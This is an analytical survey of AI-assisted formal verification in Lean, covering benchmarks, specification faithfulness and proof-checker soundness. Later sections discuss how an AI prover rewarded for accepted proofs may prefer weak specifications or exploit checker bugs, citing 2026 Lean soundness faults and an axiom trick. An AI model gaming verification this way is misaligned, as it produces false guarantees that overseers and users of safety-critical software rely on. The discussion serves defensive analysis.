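Scores in Lean then rose quickly. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the company's system, Aleph, scored 100% on Verina in May 2026 and that the benchmark's authors confirmed the result. It lists 96.8% for Harmonic's rival system, Aristotle. Verina tests whether a model can write code, specifications and proofs. Logical Intelligence doesn't state which of these the scores cover, so we can't compare them directly with the 25%.

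Part of models' apparent weakness at verification on a similar benchmark came from faults in the test. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set 161 problems in which the model has to write a specification equivalent to a hidden reference, then a program that provably satisfies the reference. At first, the best methods solved one. A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer coding agents on the benchmark, which solved up to 59 problems. Their paper, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, also reports arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and Thakur, Lee and colleagues accepted all of these findings. The agents succeeded on 75% to 96% of the entries with sound starting points.

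### Proofs inside existing projects

VeriSoftBench is a harder test than these because each theorem sits inside a real project. Xin and colleagues gave each general-purpose model eight attempts per theorem and let it use Lean's error messages to repair each failed attempt up to three times. When the models saw exactly the definitions and lemma statements that the original proof needed, Gemini 3 Pro did best with 41%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 31% and GPT-5.2 with 13%. When they had to find the relevant material in the whole repository, or in as much of it as they could take in, the scores fell to 35%, 23% and 11%.

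Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specially trained to write Lean proofs, reached only 5.6% in the easier version. Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transfer poorly to software projects. But they didn't isolate the cause. Possible causes they mention include the limited number of attempts, unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependencies and the shift away from competition problems.

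Later results cover a subset of 100 tasks, which Xin and colleagues prepared because Aristotle couldn't run on the rest. This subset is easier than the full benchmark because the prover also sees the earlier lemmas in the same file. Without those lemmas, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same tasks fell from 65 to 41. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced 94% for Aleph in a press release without mentioning that the figure was for the subset, although the company's own table makes this clear. The most recent scores come from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), by Naing Oo Lwin of Astrio Labs. It compares ordinary coding agents on their own with the same agents using Lwin's framework, which gives them Lean tools and an independent reviewer.

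| Reported | System | Solved, of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | Xin and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Aristotle | 69 | Xin and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Aleph | 94 | Logical Intelligence |
| October 2026 | Claude Code and Codex, unaided | 93 to 100 | Lwin |
| October 2026 | Claude Code and Codex, with the framework | 100 | Lwin |

The October scores with the framework drop to between 88 and 96 if we allow only Lean's three standard axioms, because some lemmas in these repositories rest on unproved gaps or on the results of compiled code. The models may also have seen the original proofs in training, since the projects are public. Lwin's framework hides those proofs while an agent works, but a model may still remember them. Lwin also didn't run the full benchmark, which includes 119 tasks from two very large repositories. Gemini 3 Pro had solved just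 11% of those, even though it saw the definitions and lemma statements that the original proofs had needed, along with as much of the rest as fitted.

Even so, these results are good evidence for premise 3 when the task is to prove a single theorem that somebody has already stated. Lwin's best agents are general-purpose coding agents with no special training as provers. The same setup, with the same model and effort setting, also solved all 672 PutnamBench problems. It cost $4.72 per competition problem, compared with $1.11 per software theorem.

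Skill also carries over from programs to theorems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company tuned Aleph to prove properties of code, then found that it was very good at competition mathematics. Aleph had solved 668 of the PutnamBench problems by May 2026. It completed all 672 by 25 August, at an average cost of about $74 each, after the company corrected the formal statements of 28 of them.

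### Whole programs

Proving one theorem in a finished project is still much easier than building a verified program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests the harder task with 43 Lean projects, most of them based on popular Python libraries and the rest on existing verified software. Each project fixes the types, function names and specifications, and the agent has to write the functions and the proofs. A small bank program, for example, has functions for creating an account and looking up a balance, and one specification is that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of 0. In total, the agents have to write 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications.

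The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. The agents failed mostly on specifications that span several modules. If the bank also had transfers, one such specification would be that transfers never change the total amount of money, which every function that touches a balance has to respect. Ye and colleagues observed that the agents tried to prove such specifications one at a time, when they should have first built a library of reusable lemmas.

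Agents were free to write the code, which sometimes helped because they could replace an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On the harder projects, agents broke proofs elsewhere when they rewrote functions.

The Fermat agents also failed until they had a platform to track the project. The Vero agents worked with ordinary coding tools, so better organisation might raise their scores considerably. Lwin reports one encouraging case, in which GPT-6 Astra completed a 28,600-line development in a benchmark's software-verification track, with an operator helping with checkpoints and giving strategic guidance. But the result concerned the calculus of constructions, a logical language related to Lean's own, so the work was closer to mathematics than to writing an application.

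The same is true of much of VeriSoftBench, where 221 of the 500 tasks are about type systems, the semantics of programming languages or verification frameworks. Vero's bank avoids mutable state, since its functions take one ledger and return another. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists concurrency, changing repositories and interaction with operating systems among the things benchmarks still need to capture. So nobody has good measurements of AI provers on the features that most distinguish programs from mathematics.

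This also explains part of Metz's claim that training is harder. An AI system that learns by trial and error needs many statements to train on. Bursuc and colleagues list collections of up to 183,000 mathematical theorems, while the verification benchmarks before theirs had fewer than 1,000 tasks. The gap is unsurprising because a program usually has no formal specification until someone writes one. The shortage mattered less than expected for small programs, where general models caught up anyway, but it could matter more for large systems, which have few verified examples.

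### Software that people use

Rust, a programming language popular for security-critical software, offers one way around the problem of shared memory. Its compiler would reject a call to `add_twice` in which both arguments refer to the same place, because safe Rust doesn't let a program change data through one name while another name for that data is in use. The tool Aeneas relies on these rules to translate Rust programs into Lean functions that take values and return new ones, with no memory to overwrite. Proofs about these functions look much more like ordinary mathematics.

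Microsoft uses Aeneas for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. According to the Lean FRO, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 on verifying production algorithms in the library. The Signal Shot challenge, announced in April 2026, has a similar aim for the Rust code of the messaging app Signal. Logical Intelligence says that Aleph is already in use on ArkLib, a cryptographic library of the Ethereum Foundation. ArkLib is one of the two repositories where Gemini 3 Pro did badly. AI agents have also verified complete programs, such as the compression library lean-zip.

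SymCrypt shows that Lean can handle code that ships in real products. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Lean FRO's note doesn't separate the AI systems' work from the experts'. Cryptography is also a favourable case, because its algorithms have public mathematical definitions, consist largely of arithmetic and rarely change. The only source for Aleph's work on ArkLib is the company itself. The evidence for premise 3 therefore comes mostly from benchmarks. The premise is well supported for small programs, much less so for whole systems and nearly untested for concurrent ones.

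### Proofs that have to keep up

Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't change after it is proved, but programs do, and any change to the code can break a proof about a program, even if the result stays the same. Suppose a programmer rewrites the loop in `Sum` to count down from n to 0. The specification stays the same, but the old invariant is now false, and the proof needs a new one, 2s = n(n + 1) − i(i + 1). A company that changes its code every week has to keep making repairs like this.

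Proofs also break when the proof tools change, and this affects mathematics too. Mathlib's contributors had to port the whole library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, finishing in July 2023. Xin and colleagues had the same problem with VeriSoftBench because Aristotle required one particular version of Mathlib. Adapting projects to that version took so much manual work that they stopped at 100 of the 500 tasks.

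AdaCore, which sells tools for the programming language Ada, has tried using an AI agent for this kind of repair. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for copying data in memory that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. He wrote it in SPARK, a version of Ada in which programmers include specifications and hints for an automatic prover, as in Dafny. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover used different search strategies and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem estimated that the repair would take him several days. He gave an agent the code, his original blog post and a few high-level hints, and it fixed the proofs in about an hour. At his request, it then simplified them so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120.

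Ochem is AdaCore's chief product officer, and this is a single case. It was also an easy one, because the code hadn't changed, he knew it was correct, and the file already contained most of the reasoning. After an ordinary change to a program, nobody knows whether a proof has failed because it is out of date or because the new code has a bug. An agent that assumes the proof is out of date could waste a lot of time trying to prove something false.

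Ye and colleagues offer a partial solution to this. In Vero, an agent may submit a formal proof that the supplied code violates its specification, or that no code could satisfy the specification. Agents found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed. A maintenance agent could likewise either repair the proof or prove that the new code is wrong, and the proof checker would confirm either result.

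If a new proof costs a dollar or so, as in Lwin's tests, it may be simpler for agents to replace an old proof than to repair it. That works for a theorem that stands alone, but in a larger system, other proofs may rely on the lemmas that the agent discards. Few benchmarks so far include the repair tasks needed to measure how well agents handle this. One that does is Dalek Bench, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses to test whether models can complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository. Until there is more such evidence, the cost of keeping a large proof up to date is harder to predict than the cost of writing it.

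## Specifications in mathematics and in software

Premise 4 is that the formal statement expresses what people want. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author intended. A proof checker can't test faithfulness, because it has no record of the author's intention. People have to read the statement and judge whether it is faithful, which is much easier for a famous theorem than for most software.

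### The Riemann hypothesis in one formula

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number s (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only if the real part of s is 1/2. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes Mathlib's Lean version, which is a single formula. The words after each `--` are explanatory comments and not part of it:

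```lean
∀ (s : ℂ),                        -- for every complex number s,
  riemannZeta s = 0 →             -- if ζ(s) is zero,
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →  -- s is not one of the exceptions
  s ≠ 1 →                         -- and s is not 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                    -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The arrows mean "if … then", and `s.re` is the real part of s.

The clause with `¬∃` excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on (n starts at 0). Without it the formula would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. An AI system could then disprove the formula in a few lines without disproving the Riemann hypothesis.

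The clause `s ≠ 1` is there because ζ has no value at 1. A Lean function has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there, and the clause stops that value from affecting the claim. The type of `1 / 2` also matters. For natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, so `1 / 2` would be 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too.

The formula is short because most of the complexity is in the definition of `riemannZeta`. The usual textbook series, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, so Mathlib uses a different definition to cover the rest of the plane. A reader who doubts that definition can check it against the theorems proved about it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists several, including ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula for ζ as a product over the primes. Complex analysis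 provides a stronger check, because only one function both agrees with the series wherever it converges and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties, so it must be the right function.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof he had found with Claude. The Lean community blog explains how volunteers confirmed that it proved the right statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formula. The volunteers put that formula in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, then confirmed with two independent tools that it was identical to the theorem in Alpöge's library.

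The separate file guards against a kind of trick that the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes. Lean's syntax is so flexible that someone can override the standard definition of the natural numbers and prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. They can also name any complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Alpöge's 175,187 files could not change the meaning of a formula in a file that didn't import them.

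Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested the formula itself. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he checked whether the proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's wording had a loophole, those statements would be unlikely to follow from it. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, but menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that this version applies only to one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

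All this checking concerned one formula and the definitions behind it. The 17 million lines of proof could contain any number of misstated lemmas without harm, because a lemma that isn't what its author meant either helps the proof anyway or is of no use to it. But people will use every theorem in a formalized textbook, so every statement in it has to be faithful.

### Misstated problems

Mathematicians also get formal statements wrong. The same page by Google DeepMind deliberately leaves out another generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, the one for Dedekind zeta functions, which are counterparts of ζ for larger number systems. Mathlib has so far defined these functions only by their series, and Lean by convention gives a series the value 0 if it has no finite sum. The series diverges at s = 1/4, so the function's value there is 0 in Lean. Since 1/4 is not one of the hypothesis's exceptions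 and its real part is not 1/2, it is a counterexample. Lean's convention therefore makes the obvious formal version of the hypothesis provably false, although the hypothesis itself is still an open problem.

Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's chat archive, includes a discussion of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Someone had claimed a result based on a formal statement from a public repository. Tomas Skrivan, a Lean user, recalled that the repository was mostly AI-generated and judged the statement wrong. He pointed out that it gives each solution a time T that is a real number. The original problem asks for solutions that last forever. If T is the time at which a solution ends, the statement would require only solutions that last a fraction of a second, which mathematicians have long known to exist.

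The best-known case with an AI prover comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 starts with a few whole numbers, say 3, 4 and 7, and lists the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of numbers from these lists, using each entry at most once. He asked this for any set of numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

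In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the formal version to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which proved it within hours. The proof uses only one idea, which is to add the entries one at a time in increasing order. If x is the next entry, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller entries from all the lists add up to at least x − 1. Suppose sums of the entries so far give every integer from 0 to their total T. Including x also gives every integer from x to T + x. Since T is at least x − 1, there is no gap between the two ranges. So every positive integer is a sum of entries, not just the large ones.

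The argument depends on the three 1s at the start of the lists. Without them, 3, 4 and 7 can't make 5 or 6, and the hard problem is whether such gaps eventually stop appearing. Erdős and three co-authors conjectured in 1996 that they do, even after removing any fixed number of small powers from each list, as long as the numbers d have no common factor. When Erdős repeated the question in later papers, he left out the condition about common factors and did not make clear whether the 1s counted. Aristotle's proof was valid for the problem as written, but it did not address the 1996 conjecture.

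Experts noticed because the argument was suspiciously short for an old open problem. With a program's specification there is rarely such a warning, since nobody has a strong expectation of how hard the proof should be.

### Specifying a sorting function

Sorting a list is about the simplest task in programming that needs a real specification. An obvious first attempt is to require the output to be in order. This Lean program satisfies that requirement:

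```lean
def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` requires every number in the list to be at most as large as each number after it. `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no pairs to compare, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof.

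We could add that the output must contain the same values as the input. This rules out a program that always returns the empty list, but a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] still passes if "the same values" means only that every value in either list appears in the other. The output has to be a permutation of the input, with every value appearing the same number of times. For lists of numbers, the specification is then complete in the sense that each input has only one possible output, its numbers in order from smallest to largest.

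| Requirement | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | returns the empty list |
| It is in order and has the same values | drops repeated numbers |
| It is an ordered permutation of the input | tries every arrangement until one is in order |
| It is an ordered permutation, found with few comparisons | reveals secret data through its timing |

The third program is useless in practice. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons.

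Adding another condition on the output can't fix this, because the two programs always return the same output. In Lean, two functions are equal if they agree on every input, so any theorem about merge sort as a function also holds for the 77-year version. To require speed, we need a richer description of the program, for example a version that also returns the number of comparisons. We can then prove that this number stays below a limit. Memory use has to be specified in the same way, since a program that copies the list at every step may return the right answer on a laptop and crash on a medical device.

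A limit on the number of comparisons a program makes does not limit how many seconds it takes. In the blog post *Test, Don't Verify*, Keles points out that modern processors guess which instructions come next and keep recent data in fast memory, so their real speed differs from what simple step-counting models predict, and it varies from one processor to another. He would not know where to begin a proof that one program is faster than another on a particular chip, but a programmer can run both and measure.

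Timing can also leak secrets. Suppose a door lock compares a typed 16-byte code with the stored one, and its specification is that it opens exactly when the two are equal. The quickest program stops at the first byte that differs. An attacker who can measure very small delays can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer, and move on to the second. This needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes. A safe program compares all 16 bytes every time. Both programs again compute the same function, so a specification that rules out the quick one has to compare two runs and require the same steps for any two stored codes. A merge sort of secret numbers can leak in a similar way, because its steps depend on their order.

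A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out properties the program needs. Human programmers usually fill such gaps without thinking, since nobody who knows what sorting is for would write `lazySort`. An AI system that searches for any program with an accepted proof has no such reason to avoid `lazySort`, unless it has learned the unstated purpose in training. The agents in Vero, the benchmark of whole programs, made sensible use of the freedom their specifications left when they chose simpler algorithms, but those specifications would have allowed bad choices too.

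### Software that nobody has specified

We know what we want from a sorting program, but Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that this isn't true of most software. It imagines aliens who threaten to destroy humanity unless it verifies the widely used C compiler GCC within a year. This would be enormously expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another C compiler. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove.

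Galois thinks that a useful specification is mathematically clean and easy to reason about, has a clear boundary, changes little as the system evolves, and has the agreement of the people who build and use the system. The famous successes of formal verification meet these conditions: compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system kernels such as seL4). Galois predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then make little further progress.

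The evidence comes mainly from Galois' clients. One client asked for the specification of a giant system might produce two slides, and another 7,000 pages of prose. When Galois finds that the system violates the document, the client may reply that the violation doesn't matter or that the company changed the requirement six months ago. When Galois asks whether some behaviour should be allowed, the client often hasn't thought about it. These conversations suggest that the missing specification isn't in anyone's head either. To write it, somebody would have to make hundreds of decisions that the company has so far managed without.

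The PDF format is the article's hardest example because it has a well-maintained public standard. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify the majority as good or bad. After several years of work on a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Galois had a formal specification that matched neither what real readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do.

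Keles similarly claims that most ordinary programs have no specification, so in practice the implementation is the specification. That leaves nothing to verify, since a program always matches its own implementation.

One reply is that a useful specification doesn't have to be complete. Galois itself accepts memory safety as a specification, and memory safety applies to a browser as much as to a sorting function. The compression library lean-zip, which an AI system converted to Lean, has a somewhat more specific specification. Its main theorem, as de Moura presents it, is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data of less than a gibibyte and any compression level. The theorem takes a few lines to state and covers the failure users fear most, losing their files.

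But a program that doesn't compress anything would also meet this specification, and so would a pair of functions that used a private format no other software could open. The theorem also doesn't cover files from other sources, and testers found a denial-of-service fault in lean-zip, in code outside the theorem. A partial specification is still much better than none, as long as people don't take the proof to mean that lean-zip has no bugs.

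Another reply is to use a simple program as the specification of a complicated one. For sorting, the simple program could repeatedly find the smallest remaining number and move it to the output. It is slow but so short that a reader can see it is right, and a proof that a fast program always gives the same result would justify the same confidence in the fast one. For patient records sorted by surname, the simple program would also specify the order of two patients with the same surname, which the ordered-permutation requirement leaves open.

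*btc-verified* (2026), a project that formalizes the Bitcoin protocol in Lean, takes this approach. Many people regard the code of Bitcoin Core, the main program that runs the network, as the specification. This makes practical sense, because if two programs disagreed about whether a payment was valid, the network could split. The project's developer accepts that this is the safe view for anyone writing production systems but hates it, because optimizations in the code often obscure the requirements. The project offers a slower version that is easier to reason about, and makes it possible to prove that a formal model of Bitcoin Core's rules is equivalent to that version. The developer stresses that the project gives no guarantee about Bitcoin Core itself.

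Keles recommends a variant that takes less work. Developers verify the simple version, write the fast one separately and run both on many random inputs to see whether they agree. The developers of Cedar, a language for access permissions, work this way. The proof covers only the simple version, but it gives the tests of the fast one a reliable answer to compare with. This works even when the fast program is too complicated to verify. It doesn't help with the decisions that Galois' clients had never made, though, because somebody writing even a simple version of a web browser would have to make every such decision.

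Some important software already has specifications. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a project that translates production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean. The specifications come from ArkLib and another library of formal cryptography, and the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but the guarantee still depends on whether the libraries' definitions are right.

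A standard worked for cryptography and not for PDF. An important reason is that cryptographic programs are supposed to reject input that breaks the rules, such as a malformed signature, while PDF readers compete to accept it. A published standard therefore supports verification only if the people who use the format enforce it.

Galois' argument is therefore strongest for existing systems that have grown over years and must work with everything around them. For new software, Keles thinks AI changes the incentives, because writing a specification saves work when the person in charge can specify the result and let an AI system keep trying until its code succeeds. Galois doubts that requiring a formal specification from the start would be worth the effort in most cases. Even the kernel seL4, one of the favourable cases, needed an abstract specification of about 4,900 lines, more than half the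 length of the C code.

### When AI writes the specification

AI can turn 7,000 pages of prose into draft formal requirements, list the contradictions between them and ask the client's staff about each one. The Galois client who wondered how long the questions would take might answer more willingly if the AI showed a concrete example of each behaviour. Galois notes that even Claude can't tell people what to want, so the staff would still have to make the decisions.

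When the same AI system writes both a program and its specification, it can make the same mistake in both, and a proof that they agree will not reveal it. Suppose a doctor asks for an infusion pump that never delivers more than 5 per hour, meaning 5 milligrams, and the AI takes it to mean 5 millilitres. The AI writes a program that enforces the 5 millilitre limit and proves that it does. The proof is valid, but if the drug contains 2 milligrams per millilitre, the patient can get 10 milligrams per hour, twice the intended limit.

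Deriving the specification from existing code is even more circular, because a bug in the code becomes a requirement. Such a specification can still help with maintenance, since a proof would show that a rewritten program behaves like the old one, bugs included. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs also has an incentive to prefer weak specifications, which are the easiest to satisfy, and it can do so without fooling the checker. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, where AI assists the humans responsible for the specifications, the risk depends on how much of the drafts those humans check.

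Keles therefore counts the translation from words to formal statement as part of the trusted computing base, which is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof doesn't cover. He distinguishes specifications that accept behaviour the author would reject from specifications that reject behaviour the author would accept. The requirement that `lazySort` meets is of the first kind. An example of the second is requiring every number in the output to be strictly larger than the one before. No permutation of [3, 3] can meet that, so the proof will fail and somebody will notice the mistake. The first kind is more dangerous because it doesn't make the proof fail.

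A specification can also assume too much. If a theorem about sorting applied only to lists that contain no numbers, a proof that `lazySort` sorts correctly would again succeed. So it is best to check the assumptions separately, for example by asking for a realistic input that satisfies all of them.

### Checking that a statement is faithful

One common check is back-translation. A second model, which hasn't seen the original request, translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the two. This would catch the pump's error if the doctor read "at most 5 millilitres per hour" in the translation. Back-translation is worse at catching omissions. The first specification for sorting would be translated as "the output is always in increasing order", which sounds like a description of sorting. The translator may also rely on names instead of definitions,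 and describe a theorem called `TheRiemannHypothesis` as the Riemann hypothesis. Replacing the names with neutral ones before translation would make this less likely.

Searching for counterexamples works better on omissions, because it produces something concrete. For a theorem, an AI system can try to prove the negation, which would expose the Dedekind problem at once. For a specification, it can look for a silly program that passes, such as `lazySort`, or try to prove that no program can pass, as the Vero agents did. Random testing does the same kind of search with less effort. Keles notes that one counterexample shows a theorem is false, while failing to find a proof does not, and that QuickChick, which looks for counterexamples automatically, is among the most popular packages for the proof assistant Rocq. All these searches still need somebody to recognize that a result is silly. A machine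 can discover that a program that drops duplicates meets the specification, but whether the specification should allow this depends on what the user wants, and some users do want duplicates removed.

A third approach is to have two people or systems write the specification independently and then prove that the two versions are equivalent. The benchmark by Thakur, Lee and colleagues works roughly this way, with a hidden reference as one of the versions. This approach exposes mistakes that only one writer makes, but not mistakes that both make, and models trained on much the same text may well share misunderstandings.

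The measured accuracy of AI-written statements depends heavily on the task. In the optimization papers of Bai, Li and colleagues, specialists found about 4% of the statements unfaithful, or one per paper. That rate is good for a draft but poor for a guarantee, because if a specification consisted of 50 such statements with independent errors, the chance that all 50 were faithful would be only about 11%. The models in that study also had precise mathematical prose to translate. In *VERINA*, where models had to specify small programs from short descriptions, the best model in 2025 wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong only about half the time.

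Newer models would surely do better than that, but the scores depend on human judgement, and about half of the reference specifications in Thakur, Lee and colleagues' benchmark are arguably wrong. If carefully curated specifications for short exercises are this unreliable, human review of larger ones can't be much of a safeguard unless reviewing them gets easier.

Review is easier if people read only what the statement depends on. A reviewer of a checked proof can skip the proof and its lemmas, but has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use, down to a library that others have already vetted. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses only definitions from Mathlib. For the pump, the theorem might be `rate ≤ maxRate patient`, which looks correct. The error could be two definitions further down, where `maxRate` uses the patient's weight and another function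 supplies 500 kilograms whenever the weight is missing from the record. A reviewer who read only the theorem would approve it. A tool can list the definitions to read, and an AI system can point out suspicious ones, but the reviewer still has to know that a missing weight should stop the pump.

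## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Premise 5 is that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, even from a prover that tries to cheat. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. The disproof was invalid, and each program accepted it because of a different bug. Four months later, the Lean community relied partly on the same two programs when it declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That confidence was reasonable, but only because the community had done much more than run two checkers.

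### What has to work

One thing we have to trust is Lean's logic. Logicians have shown that its core is free of contradictions exactly if standard set theory is, once we also assume that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Most mathematicians are comfortable with that assumption. But Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, points out that Lean 4 has a feature the earlier soundness proof doesn't cover, called nested inductive types. We define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members, and it is nested if it refers to itself inside another type. An example is a folder that contains a list of folders:

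```lean
inductive Folder where
  | mk : List Folder → Folder
```

*Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a January 2026 talk abstract for the programming-languages conference POPL, described the theory behind Lean's rules as not yet completely understood.

Lean also has three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets us treat equivalent things as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any non-empty collection, even if we have no rule for picking one. Nothing stops an author from adding more:

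```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

Lean accepts this. The command `#print axioms rh` exposes the trick, because it lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including `shortcut`.

Then there is the kernel's code. The official kernel is a C++ program of several thousand lines, so we also rely on the C++ compiler, the operating system and the processor. Finally, something has to confirm that the theorem in the author's files is the one we asked for. Jason Rute argued on Lean Zulip in May 2025 that if a tool for this purpose ever wrongly reports a match, people should treat it like a kernel bug, even though the tool is not part of the kernel. (Whether we asked for the right theorem is a question about specifications.)

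### A prover that keeps trying

Mathematicians used proof assistants for decades without worrying much about soundness bugs. An honest author's mistake gets past the checker only if it happens to trigger a bug. Suppose one in a million attempts to prove a false theorem does so. Someone who makes one such attempt a day would wait about 2,700 years on average for a success. An AI system that makes ten million attempts would succeed about ten times on average, even if it isn't looking for bugs.

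Training can make this worse. If developers reward a system whenever the checker accepts its output, exploiting a bug earns the same reward as a valid proof, and the system will learn to do more of whatever succeeds. If a theorem is true and the system can find a proof, doing so may still be easier than exploiting a bug, but a false theorem has no valid proof. False theorems matter most for safety, because if an AI-written pump controller can overdose a patient, any accepted proof of its safety must rely on a fault in the checking.

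In Lean, as in ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A single bug in the proof checker that lets a prover derive a contradiction would therefore let it "prove" that any program is safe.

### The faults of 2026

AI systems helped expose three faults in Lean in 2026. On 22 July the developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes in Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to fake a result.

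The Collatz bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, produced with AI assistance. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, which showed that the fault was in Lean. The developers had a fix within an hour of his report, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

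The kernel had left out a check on one part of certain nested inductive types. nanoda did check that part, but because of an unrelated bug it accepted some expressions that it should have rejected. Kumar's proof had such an expression in the part that the kernel skipped. The nanoda bug was already known, and a fixed version had existed for a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that the two bugs surfaced so close together because models had just become good enough to find them.

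De Moura stresses that this was an implementation bug and not a hole in Lean's logic, whose rules forbid what the kernel accepted. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses the case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. As his title suggests, one remedy is to do less in the kernel. Isabelle constructs types like `Folder` outside its kernel, from simpler ingredients that the kernel checks, so a mistake in the construction normally leads to an error message instead of a false theorem.

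*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The fault was not in the kernel. Lean has two versions of many basic functions, a logical definition for proofs and faster compiled code for programs. For one function that cuts up text, the two versions gave different results on an extreme input. The researchers combined these results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

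To do this, they needed `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so `#print axioms` listed four axioms for the proof instead of the standard three. A reader who checked the list would have been suspicious at once. The developers fixed the most dangerous part of the bug within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

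### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of three checkers has a 10% chance of containing a bug that a determined prover could exploit. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three have one is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument informally, saying that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

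That is true, and nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. But a cheating prover only needs to find a bug in each checker, not necessarily the same one, and exploit them all in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did.

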